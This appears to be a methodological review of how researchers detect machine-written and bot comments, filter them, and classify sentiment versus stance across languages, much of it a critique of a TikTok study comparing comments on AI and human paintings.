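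Some newer methods look for groups of accounts that behave alike, for instance by posting the same link within minutes of each other. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser find these methods promising but warn that the choice of threshold can be just as arbitrary. With any method, they advise researchers to check by hand the flagged accounts, or at least a random sample, and to publish the list so that others can check it.

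Hand checks can be biased as well. Hays and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to take an account for a bot if they disagree with its opinions. A reader who enjoys AI art might therefore remove some of its angriest critics. To limit this, readers could judge an account by its posting times and links before they see its comments about AI.

### How a program recognises machine-written text

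Developers usually build a text detector by fine-tuning a pre-trained language model on texts by people and texts by an LLM. The detector then estimates the probability that a new text is machine-written. As with the earthquake tweets, it may learn differences that have little to do with whether a machine wrote the text. If the human texts contain typing errors and the machine texts do not, the detector may mistake a carefully written human comment for a machine's.

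Other detectors need no labelled examples. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) used one called Fast-DetectGPT to study Reddit. Fast-DetectGPT uses a language model to calculate how probable the words of a text are, and compares the result with what slightly changed versions of the text would give. LLMs tend to choose probable words, so changes usually make their text less probable. Human text is less predictable to begin with, and changes have less effect.

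Both methods add up small clues, which is why short comments are so hard to judge. Suppose each word of a machine-written text adds d to a score on average, while each word of a human text adds zero, and the score of each word also varies randomly by about s. Over n words, the average difference between the two kinds of text grows to n × d, but the random variation grows only to s × √n. The difference measured in units of random variation is therefore

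(d / s) × √n

The table shows what this means if d/s is 0.2 and the threshold wrongly flags 10% of human texts. At that threshold, a detector that guessed at random would also flag 10% of the machine-written texts.

| Length of text | Difference in units of random variation | Machine-written texts found |
|---|---|---|
| 9 words | 0.6 | 25% |
| 100 words | 2.0 | 76% |
| 225 words | 3.0 | 96% |

The value 0.2 is made up, and the words in a real sentence are not independent, so only the pattern matters. The TikTok comment about the smile that went away has eleven words.

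For this reason, many researchers do not judge short texts. La Cava and colleagues used only texts of at least 250 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That left 9.0 million of their 38.1 million Reddit comments. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, dropped texts under 150 characters from their study of Reddit, Quora and the blogging platform Medium. Their detector, trained on texts by twelve LLMs, had an accuracy of about 0.94 on texts below that length and above 0.98 on longer ones. The comment about the smile has 48 characters, so neither team would have judged it.

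### Recent tests on short and multilingual texts

Commercial detectors are now much better than free ones, even on short texts. Jabarian and Imas tested several detectors on passages people wrote before 2020 and on matching passages from four LLMs. Among human passages of fewer than 50 words, the commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero wrongly flagged 0% to 2.5% and 0% to 3.3% respectively, depending on the type of text. A free detector trained on the output of GPT-2, a model from 2019, wrongly flagged 29% to 49%. OriginalityAI, another commercial detector, did not score some of the short passages.

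Pangram charged about $0.0016 on average for a short passage. At that price, Wang and colleagues could have checked all 456,257 of their comments for about $730. But the short passages in the test were English product reviews, restaurant reviews, blog posts and news items, not replies to a video, and people wrote only about 160 of them. The LLMs were from 2025 or earlier, and Jabarian and Imas expect such results to go out of date as models and detectors change. Jabarian and Imas also ran the machine-written passages through StealthGPT, a program that rewrites text to avoid detection. GPTZero then missed about half or more of them in most categories, while Pangram still found nearly all the long ones and most of the short ones.

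Macko, Kopal and colleagues (2024), in *MultiSocial*, tested detectors on posts and messages in 22 languages from Telegram, Twitter, Discord, WhatsApp and Gab, a small social network. They had seven LLMs paraphrase about 58,000 human texts. They compared detectors by AUC, the probability that a random machine-written text gets a higher score than a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing. Existing detectors built for other kinds of text scored between 0.35 and 0.76. After training on social-media texts in many languages, the best detectors scored between 0.95 and 0.98. The training gave them an advantage because the training texts came from the same platforms and LLMs as the test texts. Even so, the result suggests that detection in many languages is possible if the training texts resemble the comments being checked.

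### The filter in the TikTok study

Wang and colleagues used a free detector, Hello-SimpleAI's *chatgpt-detector-roberta* (2023). Its developers built it for English and last changed it in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT came out. They trained it on HC3, which *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (2023) introduced. HC3 contains nearly 40,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and finance, with answers from human experts and from ChatGPT. The training data included single sentences as well as whole answers, so some of the texts were short, but sentences from answers to such questions are very different from social-media comments.

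Sun and colleagues tested what appears to be the same detector on their own English texts. It had an accuracy of 0.686 and an F1 score of 0.602 for machine-written text. If half of the test texts were machine-written, it detected about 47% of them and wrongly flagged about 10% of the human-written texts.

The TikTok comments were in many languages, and Wang and colleagues ran the filter before having ChatGPT translate comments in languages their sentiment classifier did not cover. They therefore applied an English detector to any comments in Spanish, Arabic or Indonesian. No test of this detector on such texts is available, but Macko and colleagues tested its Chinese version, trained on the Chinese part of HC3. Its AUC was 0.72 overall, 0.90 for English, 0.81 for Spanish and 0.62 for Polish. The English version may do better or worse, but these differences make it risky to assume that a detector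 works equally well in all languages.

The numbers of comments before and after filtering were very different for the two kinds of painting.

| | AI paintings | Human paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Comments collected | 392,812 | 63,445 |
| Comments kept | 42,199 | 29,763 |
| Share kept | 11% | 47% |
| Comments collected per post | 1,898 | 302 |
| Comments kept per post | 204 | 142 |

In one place, Wang and colleagues also report keeping 39,763 comments under human paintings, which would mean they kept 63%. Their total of "over 80,000" comments fits this higher number, but the lower number appears twice in the paper.

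The filters for "@" tags and for comments without likes also contributed to these losses, and Wang and colleagues do not report how many comments each of the three filters removed. The detector may have removed only a few. A comment among 1,898 others is easily overlooked and so less likely to get a like. Viewers also shared AI paintings nearly three times as often per view as human ones, so they may also have tagged friends more often. Without separate counts, nobody can tell whether the comments removed under AI paintings were just tags or included thousands of real opinions.

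The kept comments had an average sentiment score of 0.30 under AI paintings and 0.53 under human ones. If we take these scores at face value and assume that the removed comments under human paintings had the same average as the kept ones, the removed comments under AI paintings would need to average about 0.56 to close the gap. That seems unlikely, because many of them were probably tags, which a classifier should label neutral. But the gap among the real opinions could be quite different from 0.23, since the scores leave out 89% of the comments under AI paintings.

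### How much comment text is machine-written?

The share of machine-written comments on Reddit seems to have been small, at least until 2024. La Cava and colleagues studied 51 large forums from 2022 to 2024 and describe the share of machine-written text as marginal overall. They counted only texts that the detector rated as almost certainly machine-written, so the true share among the long comments was probably higher. The highest monthly share they found was 8.5%, in a forum for teenagers in February 2023. In r/politics it never rose above 1.3%, and discussion forums generally had the lowest shares, perhaps because people who come to argue want to use their own words.

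Sun and colleagues' estimates differ greatly between platforms. The share of texts their detector flagged as AI-written rose from 1.8% to 37% on Medium between January 2022 and October 2024. On the question-and-answer site Quora, it peaked at 39% in August 2023 and then fell to about 20%. On Reddit, it rose only from 1.3% to 2.5% by July 2024. The detector wrongly flagged 1.7% of human texts from Reddit, so much of that 2.5% may be human texts flagged by mistake. Researchers who know a detector's error rates can use a formula to correct the estimated share.

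Neither team measured short comments, and both sets of data end in 2024. People have little reason to ask a chatbot for a four-word comment, but an operator of fake accounts could want thousands of them. The share of AI-written comments in a comment section in 2026 could therefore be well above or below these figures.

La Cava and colleagues found that machine-written comments expressed warmth and gave the other person recognition more often than human ones did, as is typical of chatbots. If researchers leave such comments in, the public may seem somewhat friendlier than it is. The like filter does not solve this, because machine-written comments on Reddit got about as many upvotes as human ones, and sometimes more.

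### What a filter removes when machine-written text is rare

If 5% of 10,000 comments are machine-written, a detector with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% correctly removes 400 of the 500 machine-written comments. This lowers their share from 5% to 1.2%, but the detector also removes 950 of the 9,500 human comments, so 70% of the removed comments came from people. With the error rates that the test by Sun and colleagues implies for the TikTok filter, about 80% of the removed comments would be human.

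The filter can distort the result more than the machine-written comments do. Suppose 40% of the 9,500 human comments, or 3,800, are hostile to AI. Without a filter, the measured hostile share could be anywhere from 38%, if all 500 machine-written comments are friendly, to 43%, if all of them are hostile. With the filter, it could be anywhere from 33%, if all 950 wrongly removed comments are hostile and all 100 remaining machine-written ones are friendly, to 45%, if the reverse is true. These extremes are unlikely, but they show that filtering is not automatically the cautious choice.

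How far the result moves depends on whether the filter makes more mistakes with one kind of opinion. If a share p of human comments is hostile, and the filter wrongly removes a share a of the hostile comments and a share b of the others, then

hostile share after filtering = p(1 − a) / (p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b))

If the filter wrongly removes the same proportion of hostile and friendly comments, the hostile share stays the same and only the sample shrinks. But it may well remove friendly comments more often. Someone who writes "What a stunning piece, the colours are wonderful!" sounds more like a chatbot than someone who writes "ew ai". Sun and colleagues found that machine-written texts tend to be standardised, while human ones are more informal. If a filter wrongly removes 10% of hostile comments and 25% of friendly ones, a hostile share of 40% rises to 44%. This can also distort comparisons.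 If viewers of human paintings write more careful praise than viewers of AI paintings, the filter makes more mistakes under the human paintings, which shrinks the measured difference in sentiment.

A stricter threshold helps a lot. With a false positive rate of 0.5% and a recall of only 50%, the filter would remove 250 machine-written comments and about 48 human ones. Jabarian and Imas recommend choosing the highest acceptable false positive rate first and then setting the threshold to match. Researchers can do this with comments posted on the same platform before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, since almost none of those came from a chatbot. They should check the false positive rate separately for each major language, and for praise and criticism.

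The simplest remedy is to report the results with and without the filter. A study with several filters can count the comments and repeat the main analysis after each filter. Wang and colleagues could have reported average sentiment for all comments, then without the tags, then without the comments that the detector flagged, and finally without those that had no likes. If comments under AI paintings were less positive at every step, readers could stop worrying about the filters. If the difference appeared only at the last step, the like filter probably caused it, and somebody should read a few hundred of the removed comments. A detector that finds almost no machine-written text also leaves the results unchanged, so similar results with and without a detector do not show that a corpus is free of such text.

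## Does a comment's tone show what its author thinks of AI?

After filtering, researchers label the comments that are left. In the TikTok study, Wang and colleagues measured sentiment, but they wanted to learn about stance, in this case whether people are for or against AI art. The two often agree. Somebody who writes "AI art is theft" sounds hostile and opposes AI art. These four made-up comments show how tone and stance can come apart:

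- "So happy this contest finally banned AI pictures!" is cheerful, and its author opposes AI art.
- "Leave her alone, you bullies, she can use Midjourney if she wants" is angry, and its author defends AI art.
- "Image generators learned from paintings whose painters never agreed to it" is calm, and its author is critical of AI art.
- "This looks exactly like my dog lol" is friendly, and its author gives no opinion on AI.

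A perfect sentiment classifier would label these four comments positive, negative, neutral and positive, but none of those labels would match the commenter's attitude to AI.

### A comment can have several targets

A stance has a target, and the target of a comment under an AI painting may be the picture, the person who posted it, the image generator, the company that makes it, or another commenter. In the table below, the first two comments come from the TikTok study and the last two are made up.

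| Comment | Stance on the picture | Stance on the poster | Stance on AI art |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This looks so gorgeous! Shame it's AI Art tho" | For | None | Against |
| "i think AI did kyo n yuki dirty nooo" | Against | None | Unclear |
| "You typed one sentence, stop calling yourself an artist" | None | Against | Unclear |
| "Everyone crying in these comments needs a hobby" | None | Unclear | Probably for |

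The second commenter is annoyed at how the generator drew two fictional characters, and might have loved a better picture from the same program. A single label for tone cannot distinguish this complaint from a rejection of AI art.

Comments on AI and human paintings also usually have different targets. Wang and colleagues found that many viewers of human paintings encouraged the painter, with comments such as "your art just gets better and better I'm amazed!" An AI picture has no painter whose progress viewers can follow. Part of the gap between the average scores of 0.53 and 0.30 may therefore come from viewers' kindness to the painter rather than dislike of AI. To separate the two, researchers could compare stance on the picture itself across both kinds of painting, and measure stance on AI art separately.

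Readers often disagree about a comment's target. In *Large Language Models Unpack Complex Political Opinions through Target-Stance Extraction* (Togay, Kunneman and colleagues, 2026), trained readers labeled 1,084 comments from a Reddit forum on politics, using a list of 138 possible targets. Two people read each comment, and they chose the same target only 52% of the time. When they did, they also agreed on the stance 68% of the time. A study of AI art could use a much shorter list and would probably get better agreement, but it would still need a written rule for comments like the one about the two characters.

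### Tone and stance in political tweets

The best evidence on how far tone and stance diverge comes from American politics. *Sentiment is Not Stance* (Bestvater and Monroe, 2023) begins with an earlier study of tweets about the Women's March of January 2017, a protest against the incoming Trump administration's agenda. That study used VADER, which combines a list of about 7,500 words, abbreviations and emoji that people had rated from −4 (most negative) to 4 (most positive) with rules for things like negation and capital letters. Most of the tweets scored as positive, which the study took as a sign of broad support for the march.

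Bestvater and Monroe drew a new random sample of 20,000 tweets about the march, and human readers labelled each one's tone and stance. The table covers the 19,612 tweets in their final count.

| | Positive wording | Negative wording |
|---|---|---|
| Approves of the march | 13,242 | 3,723 |
| Opposes the march | 494 | 2,153 |

Supporters wrote 63% of the tweets with negative wording, and many of them were angry at Trump. Tone carried some information, since 37% of the negative tweets opposed the march, compared with 4% of the positive ones. But supporters outnumbered opponents by more than six to one, so the modest share of supporters who used negative wording was larger than the whole group of opponents. A researcher who labeled every tweet's tone correctly and treated positive tone as support would have estimated support at 70%, when it was 87%.

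Bestvater and Monroe then tested what happens when researchers use tone to study who holds an opinion. They took about 1,500 tweets, each by a different person, and estimated each person's ideology from the accounts they followed, on a scale from −2.5 (very liberal) to 2.5 (very conservative). They compared three measures of approval: the readers' stance labels, VADER's tone scores, and the output of BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to recognise stance on the march. The percentages below are calculated from their regression results.

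| Measure of approval | Very liberal authors who approve | Very conservative authors who approve |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' stance labels | Over 99% | 11% |
| BERT, trained on stance | 96% | 34% |
| VADER, tone | 85% | 49% |

Judged by tone, about half of the most conservative authors seem to support a march against a Republican government. BERT did better, but its errors also considerably weakened the measured link between support and ideology.

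In another test, Bestvater and Monroe used a poll in which Americans describe in their own words what makes them proud, hopeful, angry or worried about politics. They kept the 7,146 answers that mentioned Donald Trump. They labeled each answer's tone by the question it answered, so every answer about anger or worry counted as negative. They took each respondent's stance from a separate question about whether they approved of Trump. Tone and stance did not match in 24% of cases. For example, some supporters were angry at Democrats for fighting Trump, and some opponents were proud of Democrats for standing up to him.

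The last test used 3,660 tweets from 2018 about the nomination of Brett Kavanaugh to the US Supreme Court, during which Professor Christine Blasey Ford accused him of sexual assault. Both sides were furious, and a tweet's tone was almost useless for identifying its author's stance. Kavanaugh's supporters wrote 53% of the negative tweets and 57% of the positive ones.

Bestvater and Monroe ran six classifiers on both sets of texts. Two were word lists, VADER and Lexicoder. Two were support vector machines (SVMs), an older kind of classifier that here used the words in a text but not their order. The other two were versions of BERT. They trained one SVM and one BERT on tone, and the other SVM and BERT on stance. The table gives each classifier's F1 scores, where random guessing would score about 0.5.

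| Classifier | Trump answers: tone | Trump answers: stance | Kavanaugh tweets: tone | Kavanaugh tweets: stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicoder | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| VADER | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| SVM, trained on tone | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| BERT, trained on tone | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| SVM, trained on stance | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| BERT, trained on stance | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

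A better sentiment classifier therefore does not solve the problem. On the Kavanaugh tweets, the BERT model trained on tone classified tone almost perfectly but did barely better than guessing on stance. Keeping only strongly worded texts does not help much. When Bestvater and Monroe split each set into moderate and extreme tweets or answers, the correlation between tone and stance was only slightly higher in the extreme texts for the march (0.48, against 0.42 in the moderate ones) and no higher in the other sets.

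A short formula shows why tone hides differences between groups. Suppose a share s of authors support something, supporters use negative wording at rate a, and opponents at rate b. Then

negative share = s·a + (1 − s)·b

If support is ten points lower in one group than in another, and a and b are the same in both, the first group's negative share is only (b − a) × ten points higher. From the counts above, b − a is 0.59 for the march, 0.51 for Trump and 0.03 for Kavanaugh. A ten-point difference in support would thus change the negative share by about six points for the march but only 0.3 points for Kavanaugh, too little to notice.

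It is hard to say which of these cases AI comments resemble. Arguments over AI art can be as bitter on both sides as those over the Kavanaugh hearings, which would make b − a small. But many viewers simply react to a picture, as they would in a review, and in such comments tone and stance usually agree. Bestvater and Monroe advise anyone who uses a ready-made tool to label at least a small sample by hand for what they want to measure.

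### The "negative" TikTok comments

Wang and colleagues did not run such a check. They use the topics found in the "negative" comments to explain why people dislike AI paintings, but the keywords for several of these topics look more like praise.

| Topic name | Share | Some of its keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperrealistic Quality | 12.82% | sick, cute, real, style, bad |
| Ambivalent Reactions | 12.72% | insane, cute, great, cool, pretty, hate, shame |
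| Appalling Superiority | 6.50% | insanely, incredibly, unbelievably, hard, crazy |

Many young TikTok users write "this is sick" and "this goes insanely hard" as compliments. A classifier that has learned the ordinary meanings of these words may well label such comments negative. Wang and colleagues noticed the friendly words in the second topic and interpreted "cute" and "interesting" as mockery. A simpler explanation for at least some of the friendly words is that the classifier mislabelled praise, though some commenters do turn from praise to disappointment when they see the AI label. One called a picture gorgeous and then wrote "Shame it's AI Art tho".

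The same problem affects some of the comments Wang and colleagues quote. They took "If you don't say AI, you won't know AI" as a sign of deep concern about AI, but the commenter may have meant that the picture was very good. The three topics together have a share of about 32%, and someone would have to read a random sample of their comments to tell how many express dislike.

The published numbers also don't fit together. If 19,071 of 42,199 comments were negative, that is 45%, and the average score could be at most 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, but Wang and colleagues report 0.30. They also report a standard deviation of 0.93. Since each comment scores 1, 0 or −1, these two figures determine the shares of positive comments (P) and negative comments (N):

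P − N = 0.30

P + N = 0.93² + 0.30² = 0.955

This gives 63% positive, 33% negative (roughly 13,800 comments) and about 5% neutral. Either one of the published figures is wrong or the two analyses used different sets of comments. The same calculation gives about 3% neutral for comments under human paintings. People commenting on TikTok posts also ask which app somebody used, request a favourite character or talk to friends, so a neutral share this low suggests that the classifier labelled many comments without a clear tone as positive or negative.

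### Sarcasm, emoji and missing threads

Sarcasm makes even human labels of tone unreliable. Bestvater and Monroe give an example in the paper's appendix: "Congratulations, Brett Kavanaugh! You've just won yourself another investigation." One reader labelled its tone positive because of the words "congratulations" and "won", and the other labelled it negative. Both recognised that its author opposed Kavanaugh. On 200 tweets that both readers labelled, their kappa was 0.30 for tone and 0.95 for stance. Kappa for tone was low partly because nearly all the tweets were negative, which makes chance agreement high. Still, the readers disagreed on the tone of 38 tweets and on the stance of only five.

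People who comment on AI art can be sarcastic in the same way. "Wow, you must have worked so hard on this" is warm praise under a human painting and probably an insult under an AI one. A classifier given only the text can't distinguish the two, so researchers should at least include the kind of post in the instructions.

Emoji can also determine what a short comment means. "Wow" is praise when followed by heart eyes but not when followed by rolling eyes. Young users often add a skull to mean they are dying of laughter, which a model could easily mistake for something grim. Some researchers delete emoji before labelling, as Griswold, Robbins and Pollard (2025) did in *Stay Tuned* with tweets about American presidential candidates. The meaning of those tweets is usually clear from the words, but deleting emoji from a three-word comment under a painting could remove the only sign of what its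 author meant.

Replies are the easiest comments to misread without the rest of the thread. "Exactly, thank you" expresses agreement with whatever the comment above it said, and "no it isn't" expresses disagreement. Togay and colleagues tested whether LLMs label Reddit comments better when they also see a few surrounding posts. OpenAI's o3 got slightly better at naming the target, but GPT-4.1 got worse, with its F1 score for targets falling from 0.73 to 0.66. However, these Reddit comments averaged 106 words and mostly made sense alone. The thread probably matters more for short TikTok replies, and researchers who cannot supply it could analyse only top-level comments.

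### Asking for the stance directly

To classify stance, researchers have to name the target. Some fine-tune a pre-trained model on comments that readers have labelled as for, against or neutral toward AI art. Bestvater and Monroe did this for the march, though without a neutral label. Others use a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They pair each comment with a sentence such as "The author opposes AI art", and the model estimates whether it follows from the comment. The easiest option is to ask an LLM whether a commenter favours, opposes or takes no position on using AI to make pictures. The no-position option is important because many comments under a painting never mention AI. Bestvater and Monroe could leave it out because nearly all their tweets took a side, but that would not work on TikTok.

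When researchers use an LLM to label comments, the wording of the request can change the result a lot. In *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?*, Burnham (2024) asked three LLMs to label 2,390 tweets about politicians by sentiment, by emotional tone and by stance on the politician. People had already labelled the tweets as supportive, opposed or without an opinion. For the two larger models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, asking for stance matched the human labels far better than the other two requests. When Burnham asked for sentiment without defining it, the models mostly returned emotional tone, and these answers matched the models' own stance labels at most about two-thirds of the time. Researchers who switch from an old word list to a modern LLM but still ask for "sentiment" may therefore still measure tone instead of opinion.

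Griswold and colleagues compared word lists, fine-tuned models and LLMs on tweets about Joe Biden and Donald Trump from around the 2020 election. Two readers, who agreed closely, scored each tweet from −1 to 1 for its stance on each candidate it mentioned. The researchers then correlated each program's scores with the readers' average, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 0.78 without extra training. The highest correlation for any word list or smaller language model was 0.54, on tweets that mentioned only Biden. For Biden in tweets that mentioned both candidates, the correlation for VADER, a word list, was −0.1, so its scores had almost no relation to stance.

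Tweets about both candidates are the closest match to a comment that praises a picture and condemns AI. GPT-4o distinguished the two targets fairly well when Griswold and colleagues asked about a named candidate. It did worse when they asked for general sentiment, particularly on these tweets. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 200 hand-labelled tweets per candidate gave the best results. Prompts that included a few labelled examples or had the model explain its reasoning came close, and in several cases the difference was too small to rule out chance.

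Togay and colleagues had LLMs name the target as well as the stance. The best model, o3, received a few examples and short descriptions of the 138 targets, and had an F1 score of 0.76 for the target and 0.87 for the stance. These scores are somewhat inflated because both human readers had agreed on all 200 test comments, which left out the most ambiguous ones. However, all the LLMs in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. A larger uncertainty is whether the results apply to comments on AI art, because the tests used English texts about politics, most of them longer and more explicit than "ew ai".

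### Separate opinions on separate features of AI

Even "AI" can be too broad a target. Someone may find a medical chatbot's answers useful and still not trust it with their health records. Wass, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Global Sentiment Toward Health AI at the Dawn of the ChatGPT Era*, therefore measured stance on six features of AI: usefulness, safety, privacy, ethics, quality and trustworthiness. They collected 786,750 English posts on X from 2023 that combined the word "health" with AI terms, and removed duplicates. For each feature, they asked GPT-3.5 Turbo whether a post agreed with, disagreed with or did not address a statement such as "AI is useful". This left 388,009 labeled posts.

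Wass and colleagues gave each post one overall label, and 65% of posts were positive toward AI, 25% neutral and 9% negative. These overall figures don't show how opinion varied by topic. Among posts that addressed usefulness, 92% were favourable, compared with 81% for trustworthiness and 67% for privacy, where the remaining third described a threat. About 81% of all posts took a position on usefulness, while 18% took one on privacy.

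The labels are fairly rough. Wass and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on 150 hand-labelled posts per feature and got F1 scores between 0.61 and 0.70. GPT-4 scored higher on all six features, up to 0.79 for safety, but the team chose the older model because it was cheaper. GPT-3.5 did about equally well on usefulness (0.69) and privacy (0.66), so the 25-point gap between them is probably real even if the exact shares are off. It is less clear whose opinions these are. Some posts came from companies, health organisations and universities, and the largest topic contained direct marketing. A company that advertises its diagnostic software as useful and secure counts as favourable on two features.

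### When tone is the right thing to measure

For some questions, researchers need to measure tone. Bestvater and Monroe give campaign advertising, news coverage and abuse in online discussions as examples. A platform that wants to know whether comment sections under AI paintings are becoming unpleasant should measure hostile language, whoever it is aimed at. Wang and colleagues suggest that platforms pay more attention to the comments under AI videos to prevent ugly incidents, and a good measure of tone suits this purpose better than a measure of stance on AI.

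Tone also matters for how posts spread. Wass and colleagues used a separate model to find emotions in the health posts. Posts with anticipation reached about 8,600 accounts on average, and posts with fear reached about 7,700. This comparison doesn't require knowing what the posters thought of AI.

Tone can be a proxy for stance in reviews, because people write reviews to judge one product. A researcher could reasonably use a sentiment classifier on app-store reviews of a chatbot, but may learn little about an author's view of AI from a complaint about the price.

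A word list may be good enough for measuring tone, but Bestvater and Monroe expect a classifier trained on similar texts to do better almost always. Researchers who use an LLM should ask it for emotional tone rather than "sentiment". The three models Burnham tested all did slightly better with that wording on 2,000 tweets that people had labelled for emotional tone.

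## How are comments in many languages classified and compared?

TikTok posts can attract comments in Spanish, Turkish and Indonesian, so researchers who keep only the English ones lose much of the data from a global platform. Researchers who keep every language can label the comments in four ways, which can be illustrated with a made-up comment from a Mexican viewer: "Está bien padre, lástima que sea IA". It means "It's really cool, shame it's AI", although "padre" normally means "father" and "bien" means "well".

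### Four ways to label one comment

The simplest method is a word list. VADER looks up each word of the comment in its English list, finds none of them, and returns a neutral score. It can also mistake a Spanish word for an English one with the same spelling, such as "sin", which means "without" in Spanish. A Spanish list would do a little better. It would probably count "lástima" as negative and "bien" as positive, but would read "padre" as "father". Rathje, Mirea and colleagues (2024), in *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis*, add that translating a list takes time and money, and that its concepts may not fit another culture. Even on 213 English headlines, word-list scores correlated at only 0.30 with human ratings, compared with 0.74 to 0.77 for three GPT models.

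A multilingual transformer is a language model pre-trained on many languages. It splits a comment into pieces from a vocabulary that all its languages share, turns each piece into numbers that depend on the surrounding pieces, and uses these numbers to estimate the probability of each label. Sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers in every language, so developers can fine-tune the model on English examples and then use it on Spanish comments. If its training data included enough Mexican slang, it may use the context to classify "padre" as praise. *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Misalignment* (Lia and Roy Dipta, 2026) describes why such models often do worse in smaller languages. A model of fixed size has less capacity for each language as developers add more, and it tends to split the words of a language like Bengali into many small fragments.

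Researchers can also translate the comment into English and then use an English classifier. A good translation program writes "It's really cool, too bad it's AI", and a poor one writes something about a father. Even a good one may correct the spelling, change capitals to lowercase or soften a rude word. *Machine Translation for Accessible Multi-Language Text Analysis* (2023), a study of tweets, supports using Google Translate because it preserved sentiment. It also preserved groups of topics when the researchers translated texts into another language and back. But translating back can hide mistakes, because a slang phrase translated word for word may come back unchanged.

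The newest method is to put the comment into a prompt for an LLM. Rathje and colleagues named the language, asked whether the text was positive, neutral or negative, and told the model to answer with a number. The model processes each comment in its original language, but it can still misread slang in languages that were rare in its training data. The language of the instructions seems to matter less. When Rathje and colleagues asked the model to classify emotions in Indonesian tweets, first with English instructions and then with Indonesian ones, the two sets of answers agreed closely (kappa = 0.95).

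### The classifier in the TikTok study

Wang and colleagues classified sentiment with a ready-made multilingual transformer, lxyuan's *distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiments-student*, from Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The word "student" in the model's name refers to distillation, in which a small model learns to copy the answers of a larger one, the teacher.

The teacher, also a multilingual model, scored how well each text fitted the sentence "The sentiment of this text is positive" and the same sentence with "neutral" or "negative" in place of "positive". The student then trained for about 33 minutes to match the teacher's output on 146,721 texts. People had already labelled these texts, but lxyuan ignored their labels because the model was meant to demonstrate the method.

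The developer reports that the student and teacher models agreed on 88.29% of texts. The test probably reused the training texts, since it covered exactly the same number. Even on new texts, agreement would only show how well the student copies the teacher, not how accurate it is. If the teacher were right about 70% of comments, a student with 88.29% agreement could be right about anywhere from 58% to 82%. The student also learns the teacher's mistakes, and training it on more of the teacher's answers would not remove them.

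One such mistake may be avoiding the neutral label, which would help explain why so few TikTok comments came out as neutral. Hugging Face's *Report for lxyuan/distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiments-student*, an automated scan of the model on about 320 English posts, gives examples of the same problem, such as a headline about a merger between Monsanto and Syngenta that people had labelled neutral but the model rated negative with a probability of 0.95. The label also changed for 48% of posts when the scan put them in capitals and for 16% when it added typing errors, though some of these were close calls. In all three examples it gives with capitals, the label changed to positive, so this classifier might well label "AI ART IS THEFT" positive.

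Lia and Roy Dipta tested four models, one of which appears to be this student, on 7,350 Bengali sentences and their English translations, which should receive the same label. The student labeled one version positive and the other negative in 28.7% of cases. For example, it rated "This is a complete disaster and I hate it" strongly negative in English and positive in Bengali. XLM-T, a larger model fine-tuned on tweets in many languages, gave opposite labels in only 3.6% of cases. Part of this difference may arise because a model that rarely uses the neutral label has more chances to give opposite labels. Small size doesn't fully explain the difference either, because another small model built on the same base had a rate of 8.6%.

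The twelve languages listed for the student model, PromptLayer's *distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiments-student*, are English, Arabic, German, Spanish, French, Japanese, Chinese, Indonesian, Hindi, Italian, Malay and Portuguese. Bengali is not among them. Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT translate comments in all other languages into English before the student model labelled them. The Bengali result suggests that translating these comments was a better choice than having the model label the originals.

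Wang and colleagues classified some comments in their original language and others in translation. The student model classifies a Spanish comment as the viewer typed it, with its slang and spelling mistakes, but it classifies a Turkish comment from ChatGPT's English translation, which is probably tidier and may be gentler or blunter than the original. If Turkish comments then seem friendlier than Spanish ones, the translation may be the reason. The comparison between AI and human paintings avoids this problem only if both attracted a similar mix of languages, and Wang and colleagues do not report the mix.

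To test how much the translation matters, researchers could have ChatGPT translate 500 comments in Spanish, Arabic and Indonesian as well, then have the student model label both the originals and the translations. If few labels changed, they could reasonably combine the two groups. If many changed, they could translate every comment or use an LLM to label them all, so that at least the method stays the same.

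### Accuracy by language

Rathje and colleagues tested three GPT models on tweets that people had labelled positive, neutral or negative. The table gives the F1 score, averaged over the labels, for the best GPT model in each language and the best classifier from earlier research.

| Language | Best GPT model | Best earlier classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| English | 0.69 | 0.68 |
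| Hausa | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Yoruba | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Kinyarwanda | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Amharic | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Igbo | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Swahili | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Twi | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Tsonga | 0.45 | 0.61 |

The earlier classifiers for English and Arabic date from 2017. Those for the African languages date from 2023 and were trained on tweets from the same collection as the test, which gave them an advantage over the GPT models. The number of speakers is a poor guide to accuracy. GPT did better in Kinyarwanda, which has 15 million speakers, than in Swahili, which has about 220 million.

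These scores are now out of date, and they were rising fast at the time. In Amharic, F1 rose from 0.23 with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.65 with GPT-4 Turbo, released less than a year later. But in English and Arabic, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored slightly higher than its successors, partly because GPT-4 more often labelled neutral tweets positive or negative. A team that switches to a newer model halfway through a study may therefore see the share of neutral comments fall because of the switch alone.

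More recent tests show smaller differences between large languages but a wide gap for small ones. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) measured general linguistic ability, not sentiment, with tests on which guessing would score 50%. Google's open model Gemma 4 scored about 99% in the languages with the most training text. All the models tested scored between 60% and 69% in the languages with the least. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) tested three popular LLMs on comprehension in 12 languages. The models did well in every language, though worse than people. They did better in several Romance languages than in English, so researchers cannot assume that English will give the best results.

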